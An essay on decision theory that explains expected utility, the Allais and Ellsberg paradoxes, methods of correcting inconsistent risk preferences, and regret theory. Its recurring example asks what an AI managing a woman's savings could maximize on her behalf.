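# Allais, Ellsberg and attitudes to risk that expected utility cannot represent: what could an AI maximize for such a person?

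## Expected utility and the choices that contradict it

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The chooser assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, then take the option with the largest total. Daniel Bernoulli used a version of this rule in the eighteenth century. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded the modern theory by deriving the rule from a few conditions on a person's preferences. Within a decade, the French economist Maurice Allais had found choices that many sensible people make but that no set of utilities can reproduce. In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published further choices that don't fit the rule,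 whatever probabilities the chooser is assumed to assign.

These choices are a problem for anyone who wants a machine to decide on another person's behalf. Suppose an AI system manages a woman's savings and has to choose for her between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000 dollars, with nothing otherwise. She is its principal, the person on whose behalf it chooses. The gamble pays 3,200 dollars on average, so an AI that maximizes average money will gamble, which she might hate. The usual advice is for the AI to maximize her expected utility instead, because utilities can reflect her caution as well as her liking for money, but this only helps if she has a utility function for the AI to find.

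### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. The 80 percent gamble is a lottery and so, trivially, is the certain 3,000 dollars. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to know what somebody's preferences among lotteries have to be like for her to choose as if she were maximizing expected utility. Textbooks now give four conditions:

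- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, she likes some mixture of A and C exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she keeps that preference after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

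Philosophers have quarrelled with all of them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes completeness look doubtful: is it better for two more people to learn to read, or for two more people to reach the age of sixty? Somebody could reasonably have no view. Continuity bothers people when one of the outcomes is death, since they feel that no odds could justify risking a life for ten dollars. (The same people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.)

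The independence axiom is the one that matters here, and there is a good argument for it. The mixture can be treated as a coin toss in which she gets her pick of A or B on heads and gets C on tails. Her pick matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case she prefers A, so it seems she should pick A whatever C is. Yet von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms, which *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) quotes in full, has no separate condition of this kind. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin) describes how other theorists only gradually recognized the condition as they reworked the system after the war.

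The theorem runs as follows, for a finite set of outcomes. A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value ranks every lottery as she does. A lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, … has the expected utility

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and of any two lotteries she prefers the one with the larger sum. Such a u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. She need not do any arithmetic or ever have heard of utility; the theorem concerns the pattern of her preferences.

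The proof starts with the best and worst of the outcomes. By continuity, every other outcome x has a probability u(x) such that she is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that pays the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. By independence, she remains indifferent when that lottery replaces x inside a larger one. Replacing every outcome this way reduces any lottery to one between the best and worst outcomes. Its chance of paying the best is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which she wants to be as high as possible. Without independence, the numbers u(x) still exist, but their probability-weighted sum need not match her preferences between lotteries.

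### Reading utility off indifferences

The proof also gives a way to measure utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with holidays. Suppose the principal prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure by how much, the AI sets u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. It then offers her a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, and raises the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

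The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If the AI had assigned them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have been at 4, and every number on the new scale would equal four times the old one plus one. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. A utility whose zero and unit are the only arbitrary choices is cardinal, and ratios of differences on it have meaning, as they do for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

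Expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one lottery gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we could replace the 5 with a 10, and the second lottery would then have the higher average, 5.

With cardinal numbers, the AI can evaluate lotteries she has never considered. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam scores 0.375. A 40 percent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, scores 0.40, so the AI should choose the second lottery. It cannot use these numbers to weigh her holiday against her brother's, because the procedure doesn't establish how the unit of her scale compares with the unit of his.

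### Risk aversion is not the obstacle

A cautious person can turn down a gamble that pays more on average and still satisfy expected utility theory, because the shape of her utility function u represents her caution.

Suppose the woman's utility for money gained is the square root of the dollar amount. Then 3,000 dollars has a utility of about 54.8 and 4,000 dollars a utility of about 63.2. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 63.2, or about 50.6, so she takes the certain 3,000 dollars. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble, is 2,560 dollars, which is 640 dollars below its average payout. Anyone whose utility curve flattens as the money grows will also value a gamble at less than its average payout. Someone whose curve steepens seeks risk, and someone whose curve is a straight line cares only about the average.

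In 1948, Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed reading attitudes to risk from the curvature of utility. According to Mongin, the economist Jacob Marschak introduced the term "risk-aversion" two years later. Because the curvature of the woman's u reflects her caution, an AI that knows u will rightly leave the 4,000 dollars alone. It can account for any degree of ordinary caution in this way.

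### Allais's two problems

Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, set out a pair of choices for which curvature is no help. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which at the rate Savage used came to roughly 285,000 and 1.4 million dollars of the time, as Heukelom notes. Later writers prefer round dollar figures. The first choice is between

- A: 1 million dollars for certain
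- B: an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million, and a 1 percent chance of nothing

and the other is between

- C: an 11 percent chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 percent chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and then D, though the share varies considerably between experiments. They may choose A because it guarantees a fortune, while B carries a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. Between C and D, they will probably get nothing either way, and C's 11 percent chance of winning feels much like D's 10 percent, so they may choose D because 5 million is much more than 1 million.

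Now look for the utilities. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so let u(nothing) = 0. If she prefers A to B, then

u(1M) > 0.89u(1M) + 0.10u(5M),

and subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M).

If she prefers D to C, then

0.10u(5M) > 0.11u(1M).

No utility curve can represent a person who prefers A to B and D to C, because the ratio of u(1M) to u(5M) would have to be both above and below 10/11. Expected utility can represent a very cautious person, whose ratio is above 10/11 and who takes A and C, or a bolder person, whose ratio is below 10/11 and who takes B and D. It can also represent someone whose ratio is exactly 10/11 and who is indifferent in both choices.

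A numbered draw makes the structure plainer. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, lay the options out as bets on a hundred tickets, one of which wins. With the dollar prizes above, the payoffs are:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
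| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Without the last column, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option she takes. This is why the reversal that appears when an outcome shared by both options is replaced by another is called the common consequence effect.

These choices violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) rewrites each option as a mixture. With probability 0.11 she gets either a certain million or a lottery Q, which has a 10/11 chance of 5 million, and with probability 0.89 she gets the outcome both options share. Under independence, if she prefers the million to Q, she must choose the option containing the million both times, and if she prefers Q, she must choose the option containing Q both times.

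The rewriting assumes that she treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Mongin points out that a critic could blame this assumption instead of independence, and that most theorists have blamed independence partly because that makes it easier to build an alternative theory. This leaves a gap in the case against the independence axiom, but it makes no difference to the AI, because the two inequalities above have no solution whichever assumption is at fault.

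Allais also had another line of attack, and its best-known version brings back the woman's savings. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, take the canonical numbers from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 asked about the following pair:

- 3,000 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of 4,000
- a 25 percent chance of 3,000, or a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

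The lower pair is the upper pair with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. If she takes the certain 3,000, then u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). If she then prefers the 20 percent chance of 4,000, as people often do, then 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. A reversal that appears when the chances of winning in both options shrink by the same factor is called the common ratio effect. It violates independence for the same reason as before, because each option in the lower pair is a one-quarter chance of the option above it and a three-quarters chance of nothing.

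An AI trying to learn her utility would conclude from the upper pair that 3,000 dollars is worth more than four fifths as much to her as 4,000 dollars, and from the lower pair that it is worth less than that. If it only asks about choices that include a certain sum, it will later choose the 25 percent chance of 3,000 on her behalf, which she does not want. If it only asks about long shots, it will give up the certain 3,000 for a gamble she would refuse. Mongin mentions that Allais noticed something similar in the answers to a 1952 questionnaire, and that later researchers repeatedly confirmed that the shape of a utility curve fitted to one person's choices depends on which kind of choice the experimenter used.

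### When nobody states the probabilities

So far the odds for every option have been given, but in most decisions they are not. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather records, but she still has to judge how far they apply to this mountain on this day.

Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He replaced lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a pleasant walk to dry weather and a miserable one to rain. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she ranks acts by their expected utility, given a cardinal utility function and a unique probability function. Her choices can therefore reveal her beliefs as well as her tastes. If she would rather win a prize on heads than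 on tails, she thinks heads is more likely.

The sure-thing principle takes the place of the independence axiom here. It requires that states in which two acts give the same result not affect the choice between them. Savage illustrated it with a businessman considering a property purchase just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee object that the story better fits dominance, a weaker principle, because the businessman compares two acts and finds one better in every state. The sure-thing principle requires consistency across four acts. I think their objection matters because hardly anyone wants to give up dominance.

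 Allais certainly did not, so the story makes the sure-thing principle look safer than it is.

The person who takes A and D in the ticket table breaks the sure-thing principle as well, since the two options in each choice pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Allais gave only probabilities, however, so the principle applies only after someone adds the tickets. Mongin complains that nearly everyone in the early 1950s, including Allais, blurred the difference between Savage's principle and independence.

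Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, attacked Savage's theory from another side. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells the bettor. She draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 dollars | nothing | nothing |
| Black | nothing | 100 dollars | nothing |
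| Red or yellow | 100 dollars | nothing | 100 dollars |
| Black or yellow | nothing | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". Within each choice, a yellow ball pays the same on either bet, so by the sure-thing principle yellow should not affect the choice, and someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

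Try to find the probabilities. If she prefers red to black, then P(red) > P(black). If she prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). Putting in the known figure for red does not help. Her bets then imply that black has a probability below 1/3 and that yellow does too, although together they make up two thirds of the urn. Nor does it help to call every mix of black and yellow equally likely. That gives an expected 30 black balls, a 1/3 chance of black, and no reason to prefer either bet in either choice.

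Changing her utilities does not help, because the only outcomes are 100 dollars and nothing, and any utility function on which more money is better ranks the bets by their probability of winning. Allais's choices rule out every utility function without calling the probabilities into question, whereas Ellsberg's rule out every assignment of probabilities. Economists call the usual pattern ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones. Ellsberg thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, with people acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they were by their own best estimates.

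### Paris, May 1952

Allais's example came out of a quarrel at a conference on risk, which the French national research centre hosted in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson led the defence of expected utility. Allais and two other Frenchmen, the economic engineers Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat, opposed them. Pawitan and Lee repeat the familiar story that Allais presented the paradox at the meeting, but Mongin found no trace of it in the published proceedings, including the discussions. Allais seems to have put one or more such problems to Savage in a conversation outside the formal sessions. Savage's answers contradicted his own theory, though he later reversed one of them.

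Allais was asking whether the "rational man", as opposed to the "real man", has to maximize expected utility. Most textbooks now present the example as evidence that the theory misdescribes how people behave, but hardly anybody at the 1952 conference except Friedman was defending it as a description. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining real behaviour.

Allais thought that a person could violate independence and still be rational. As Mongin reconstructs his view, a rational person orders her options consistently, uses objective probabilities when she can get them, and never turns down a lottery that gives her better chances at every level of prize. These conditions do not imply independence. A very prudent person may value certainty itself, which only A offers. She may also think that chances complement one another, and so value an 11 percent chance of a million differently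 when the other 89 percent also pays a million than when it pays nothing. Mongin thinks these reasons are good enough to show that a person who takes A and D is not irrational. They do not show that a person who takes A and C is mistaken, which Allais sometimes also wanted to conclude.

### What is left to ask

Allais also disputed what utility measures. The 1952 questionnaire included questions without lotteries, such as whether people preferred inheriting 10 million to inheriting nothing more strongly than they preferred inheriting 150 million to 10 million. Allais believed that strength of preference was real and measurable, and that one couldn't simply infer it from a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

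If the woman takes A and D, she has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so the AI cannot find one by asking better questions. She may still have an outcome utility, a function u that measures how much each sum is worth to her. In that case, something else in her attitude to risk explains why the expected value of u doesn't match her ranking of lotteries. Or she may have no such function, and the numbers the AI derives from her answers are products of the questions it happened to ask. Whether she has any cardinal utility depends on which theory of her choices is right.

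What the AI should do for her is a separate question. Even if it knew her outcome utility and exactly how she departs from expected utility, it would still have to decide whether to choose D for her or treat her preference for D as a mistake. It could also copy her choices, including A and D, simply because they are hers, without knowing anything about her utility.

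## The view that violations are mistakes to be corrected

No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents the preferences of a woman who takes the certain million (A) and then the long shot at five million (D). A defender of expected utility can accept this and still want an AI to maximize her utility, because one of her two choices may be a mistake that she would take back if she saw it clearly. The defender would argue that her underlying preferences are consistent and that the AI should look for the utility function that represents them.

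### How Savage changed his answer

When Allais put the problem to him, Savage chose A and D. He is the best-known example of someone who later reversed a choice, and he described the reasoning that changed his mind in *The Foundations of Statistics*. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs that reasoning step by step.

Savage devised the table of a hundred tickets himself, with prizes of 500,000 and 2.5 million dollars. He set aside tickets 12 to 100, on which his choice makes no difference. With only tickets 1 to 11 left, both problems depend on whether he would give up an outright gift of 500,000 dollars for ten chances in eleven of 2.5 million. Savage thought that this conclusion had a claim to be objective, but that the choice itself was a matter of taste. He found that he would keep the gift, so he stayed with A and switched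 from D to C. He wrote that in switching "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to D.

He compared it to buying a car. A man about to pay $2,134.56 for one is tempted to order a radio with it, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41, and the difference looks trifling. Then he reflects that he certainly would not spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car, and he realizes that he was about to make a mistake.

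The ticket argument is strong because it directly answers the usual defence of A and D, that a small risk of ending up with nothing matters more when the alternative is a sure fortune. The bolder option does worse only on ticket 1, and by 500,000 dollars in both problems. In each problem, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option she chooses, so it is hard to see why she should accept a one in a hundred chance of losing that much in one problem but not in the other.

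Even Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who did most to show that people violate the theory, took Savage's side on this. They wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them, but often get no chance to notice. Dietrich and colleagues quote a similar test proposed by the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, under which behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after someone has shown her the analysis. By that test, choosing A and D was irrational for Savage.

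### From Savage to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first research institutes concerned with the risks of AI, discussed the Allais problem in blog posts in 2008. In his version, people first choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, and then between a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and a 33 percent chance of $27,000. Most people choose the certain sum in the first case and the larger prize in the second, which is the common ratio effect with smaller differences between the options.

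Allais had treated such choices as evidence against the axiom, but Yudkowsky treated them as evidence about the brain. He argued that the solid feeling of a certain 24,000 dollars reflects how people process gambles and gives no direct information about which gamble is wiser. He added that somebody could charge such a person a penny to switch one way and another penny to switch back, though this argument depends on how she handles a sequence of choices.

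Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to let a machine that lacks the feeling choose for her. But the machine would still have to work out her utilities from her answers, which contradict each other.

### Measuring the utility underneath

The same problem arises in medicine. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers do not fit expected utility, and the physician must decide what to do with them.

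Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a way to correct the answers. They started from two standard ways to measure utility. One fixes a gamble and asks for its certainty equivalent. The other fixes a sure outcome and asks what chance of the best outcome would be equally good. The AI used this second method to measure the utility of a holiday in Bangkok. Under expected utility, both methods must give the same utilities. In practice, people usually seem more cautious when they name a chance than when they name a sure outcome.

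Their remedy is to interpret the person's answers with prospect theory but make the decision with expected utility. In prospect theory, people give probabilities distorted weights and feel losses more keenly than gains. The analyst works out which utilities would have led a person with both tendencies to give those answers, then removes the tendencies and calculates expected utility from those utilities and the stated probabilities.

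Suppose the woman says that 25 dollars for certain is exactly as good to her as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Set u(nothing) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The plain reading is

u(25) = 0.5 × u(100) = 0.5.

But the estimates that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) made for the later version of their theory imply that a typical person gives an even chance of a gain a weight of only about 0.42. If she does the same, her answer means

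u(25) = 0.42 × u(100) = 0.42.

So she likes 25 dollars less than the plain reading suggests. Part of her reluctance to gamble came from undervaluing the even chance.

She could also be asked the reverse question of what chance of 100 dollars would make her willing to give up a sure 25. She may think of the 25 dollars as already hers and see the gamble as risking a loss. Winning would raise her utility by 0.58. Losing would lower it by 0.42, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as equal gains, so it feels like a drop of 0.945. In their theory, a 70 percent chance of the gain has a weight of about 0.53 and a 30 percent chance of the loss has a weight of about 0.33. The weighted gain and loss are then both roughly 0.31, so she answers 70 percent. An AI that accepted this answer without correction would set u(25) at 0.70, having just set it at 0.50. After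 correction, both answers give 0.42.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods in an experiment. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, describes the discrepancy as greatly reduced and accepts the result as evidence that loss aversion caused it. But it doesn't follow that the corrected utility is the true one. The procedure makes two measurements agree, and calling what they agree on "true utility" is a matter of definition.

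The correction changes what the AI does for her. With the same weights for her own choices, two further decisions come out like this:

| Options | She takes | AI with u(25) = 0.50 | AI with u(25) = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dollars for certain, or a 45% chance of 100 | the certain 25 | the certain 25 (0.50 against 0.45) | the gamble (0.42 against 0.45) |
| a 50% chance of 25 dollars, or a 22.5% chance of 100 | the chance of 100 | the chance of 25 (0.25 against 0.225) | the chance of 100 (0.21 against 0.225) |

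The lower row is the upper row with both chances of winning halved, so she shows the common ratio effect. Both AIs are consistent, and each overrules her once. The corrected AI does so in the upper row, where it gives up a certain 25 dollars for a 45 percent chance of 100, although she has said she would want at least a 50 percent chance. A defender would answer that she asked for 50 percent only because an even chance felt like 42 percent, and that the AI has no reason to copy that feeling.

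This defence assumes that her weight for an even chance is 0.42, a figure taken from other people's choices. If she weights probabilities correctly, the plain reading was right and the correction has introduced an error. The AI could estimate her own weights from a longer series of questions, or it could use a method from Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, which doesn't require her weights.

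Their method compares gambles with gambles. On a coin toss, the AI offers her 100 dollars on heads and 20 on tails, and asks what prize on heads would make up for getting nothing on tails. Suppose she says 130. The AI then offers 130 on heads and 20 on tails and asks again, and she says 165. Each increase on heads compensates for the same loss on tails, so the step from 100 to 130 is worth as much to her as the step from 130 to 165, whatever weight she gives to heads. The method requires a few more questions and somewhat more complicated lotteries, and it assumes that she has a utility function to measure.

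By Sugden's account, Bleichrodt and colleagues admitted that the existence of true underlying preferences was controversial, and they offered the correction as a fallback for when somebody has to make a decision using "quick and dirty" data. They would rather have an interviewer ask the client to reconsider the answers that conflict.

### Which choice was the mistake?

Savage's self-correction looks like a model for such an interview. Dietrich and colleagues think his reasoning was sound as far as it went. They test it against the philosopher John Broome's worry that believing an axiom is a requirement of rationality does not give a person a way to come to satisfy it. The worry does not apply to Savage, because he never argued from the axiom. He found that he preferred C to D assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 would win, and was indifferent between them assuming that one of the other tickets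 would. He concluded that he preferred C overall, by a step that simply seemed right to him. His old preference for D then faded without further reasoning.

They deny that this exposed an error in D. Savage knew the prizes and the probabilities when he first chose. He made no slip in reasoning, because his liking for D was immediate, and he did not suffer a lapse of self-control. Only the description in front of him changed. Given a list of probabilities, people tend to compare a 90 percent chance of nothing with an 89 percent chance, which look alike, whereas given the ticket table they tend to compare a 1 percent chance of nothing with no chance of it, which look very different. Similarly, 93.85 dollars looks small beside the price of a car and larger by itself. Savage trusted the ticket table with good reason, since his theory describes every decision as such a table. Somebody else could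 go through all his steps, notice that her preferences now conflict, and find that the one for C is the one that fades.

The table also specifies which tickets win, which the probabilities in Allais's problem don't determine. If C pays on tickets 1 to 11 and D on tickets 12 to 21, every probability is the same as before, but the two problems no longer match ticket by ticket. Savage could pick an arrangement in which they match because his theory implies that the arrangement makes no difference, but someone who doubts the theory might want a reason that doesn't depend on it.

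A defender can reply that all these descriptions fit the same gambles, and that a person whose choice depends on the description has made a mistake. That seems fair, but it only shows that she should change one of her choices, and the two methods of correction can disagree about which. Savage would tell the woman in the table above that both rows depend on whether she would swap a certain 25 dollars for a 45 percent chance of 100. She would not, so by his method she should be cautious in both rows, whereas the correction by Bleichrodt and colleagues makes her bold in both.

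Savage's case has the same difficulty. The 1992 estimates give ten chances in eleven a weight of only about 0.72, so when he consulted his taste and kept the gift, he may have undervalued the gamble through the same distortion that the correction is supposed to remove. If so, D was the right choice for him all along and he was mistaken in choosing A.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that there may be no fact about which correction is right. Suppose that expected utility is the correct theory of rationality and that the woman ought to obey it. She can do so by becoming either more cautious or bolder. If she has never formed a settled attitude to risk, neither the theory nor her own attitudes determine which. It follows that she ought to have a precise utility function, but not that she already has one for somebody else to discover. This is an objection to any method of correction,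 however good its data, when her attitudes are unsettled. An AI could still correct her if she has a settled attitude and merely misjudged one of the options.

### The inner expected-utility maximizer

Infante and colleagues object to the idea that a person's errors hide a true utility function. They think it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's wishes before they become choices. Economists have studied the shell in detail but say almost nothing about how the agent inside forms its preferences, or why those preferences should satisfy the axioms.

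One of their examples involves a superhuman reasoner, with Einstein's intelligence, a chess computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, who is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. The superhuman version's abilities wouldn't obviously make him immune to this effect, because Joe didn't miscalculate anything. Sugden makes a similar argument about probability weights. The people in these experiments behave as if they had the odds wrong, but they have read the exact odds on the page, so it is not clear what false belief the correction removes.

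Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned this critique's claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy, instead of satisfying such preferences, should make it easier for people to choose. He had earlier defined a preference as a person's overall ranking of two options in the light of everything she thinks relevant. Such a ranking is more like a judgement than a feeling, so it can be mistaken. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, replied that this defence also relies on an inner rational agent.

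Thoma offers a version of the view that avoids the strange picture of a second chooser inside the woman, and it seems to me a better one. The corrected preferences can be the ones she ought to have, given her actual desires and commitments, even if they exist nowhere in her head. In the same way, a traveller who wants to reach Cardiff ought to take a certain train even if she has never heard of it. The AI still faces the problem of the two directions, since the woman's desires may not determine how much risk to take in pursuing them.

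Sugden suggests keeping Bleichrodt and colleagues' procedure but dropping the claim that it uncovers a person's true preferences. A public official who allocates health care has to justify many decisions to many people, so she can reasonably want a consistent measure of each person's welfare. The procedure provides one that stays fairly close to what people choose. On this view, the demand for consistency comes from the official, and a citizen whose choices don't meet it has made no error. Sugden calls this regularisation. He extends it to a financial adviser whose client expects a coherent plan that reflects her attitude to risk, even though she doesn't know what the model behind it would look like. An AI that manages her savings is in much the same position as the adviser.

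Such an adviser has to make choices that the client's answers do not settle. One sensible condition, which Sugden calls conservation, is that the procedure should change nothing for a client who already obeys expected utility. Using borrowed weights violates this condition. If a client obeys the theory and is indifferent between 25 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars, her u(25) is 0.50, but the standard correction would change it to 0.42.

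The adviser must also decide how much of her caution to remove. Bleichrodt and colleagues treated the curvature of a person's utility as a real preference and corrected only the probability weights and the sensitivity to losses. Sugden notes that in Tversky and Kahneman's theory, nearly all caution about modest sums comes from psychological effects that they would count as biases. An adviser who corrected for all of these effects would put u(25) close to 0.25 and give up her certain 25 dollars for a 30 percent chance of 100.

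## The view that regret and disappointment belong in the outcomes

The methods of correction assume that at least one of the woman's Allais choices is a mistake. Another way to defend expected utility is to accept both choices and locate the mistake in the analyst's list of outcomes, which uses "nothing" for two results she sees as different. If she takes B and ticket 1 is drawn, she gets nothing after turning down a certain million. If she takes D and loses, she gets nothing from a gamble she was likely to lose, and she would almost certainly have got nothing with C as well. If the list separates these results, A and D can both maximize her expected utility.

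### How bad the regret has to be

Let u(nothing) = 0, u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 2, and let getting nothing after refusing a sure million have a utility of −d. Then A is worth 1, and B is worth

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01 × d = 1.09 − 0.01d.

She prefers A only if d is greater than 9. The other choice has no sure million to refuse, so d does not apply, and D has a higher expected utility than C (0.20 against 0.11).

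If d = 9, the regret would have to be nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. That is very strong regret, but the choices that follow from it are less extreme. She would keep a sure million unless she were offered a better than 10 in 11 chance of 5 million, and plenty of cautious people would do the same.

The figure also depends heavily on how much she values the larger prize. If u(5M) is v, she chooses A when d > 10v − 11, and D beats C whenever v is above 1.1. For someone with v = 1.2, who values 5 million only a little more than 1 million, d needs only to exceed 1. The common ratio choices are even easier to explain. If her utility is simply the number of dollars, the 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 200 dollars more than the certain 3,000, but it leaves her with nothing one time in five. She will take the certain sum if her regret in that case is worth just over 1,000 dollars,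 which is plausible.

### Regret on both sides

Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, turned this idea into a general theory of choice, and David Bell published a similar one the same year. In both, the value of a result depends partly on what the other option would have paid, because she regrets getting less and rejoices at getting more. In each state of the world, she subtracts the second option's utility from the first's, applies a function Q to the difference, and weights the result by the state's probability. She then adds these up and picks the first option if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. If Q is linear, she makes the same choices as under expected utility. If she is averse to regret, Q is convex, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones that add up to it.

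This theory counts regrets that the simple story leaves out. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that someone who takes the sure million may also regret her choice if one of tickets 2 to 11 is drawn and she sees that B would have paid 5 million. If that regret costs her r, then A is worth 1 − 0.10r, and d has to exceed 9 + 10r. If r is 0.5, d has to exceed 14.

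A more serious problem is that, on tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. If she compares the options ticket by ticket, her regrets are the same in both of Allais's choices. Getting nothing on ticket 1 is as regrettable under D as under B, because C would have paid a million, just as A would have. She will therefore choose either A and C or B and D. As Baccelli and Mongin put it, this kind of regret satisfies the sure-thing principle and so cannot produce the Allais pattern.

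Loomes and Sugden obtained the pattern by assuming that the two options depend on separate draws. Take someone with v = 1.2 whose Q raises each difference to the power 1.5:

| Choice | Weight for the safer option | Weight for the bolder option | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.0100 | 0.0089 | A |
| C or D, same tickets | 0.0100 | 0.0089 | C |
| C or D, separate draws | 0.0990 | 0.1180 | D |

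The last two rows have the same probabilities and prizes. With separate draws, D often wins when C would have paid nothing, and Q gives these large differences extra weight. So regret theory can explain choosing A and D for some arrangements of the tickets, but not for Savage's.

Even then, this person takes A only if regret is strong enough that a utility difference of 1 counts more than ten times as much as a difference of 0.2. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, measured Q for 56 students with sums from 200 to roughly 1,200 euros, after first obtaining the utilities by Wakker and Deneffe's method. By the median answers, a difference five times as large counted 4.33 times as much, compared with exactly 5 times under expected utility. Q was convex for 30 students and concave for 12, but for most of them it was concave at the smallest differences.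 Regret over millions may be stronger, but at these stakes it was much too weak to make someone choose A.

A defender could give up the ticket-by-ticket comparison and suppose that she never learns which ticket won. If B pays nothing, she still knows that she could have had a million. If D pays nothing, any of 90 tickets may have won, and only one of them would have paid her under C. The Allais pattern then requires the knowledge that she missed a million to hurt more than ninety times as much as a one-in-ninety suspicion that she did. This is plausible, because such a faint suspicion may not hurt at all. Not knowing the ticket also spares her most of the regret about A. But d must still exceed 9 if she values 5 million twice as much as one million.

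### Disappointment

A person feels regret when another option would have paid more than the one she chose, and disappointment when the same option could have paid more. She can therefore be disappointed even if she had no choice. Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, also developed theories of disappointment.

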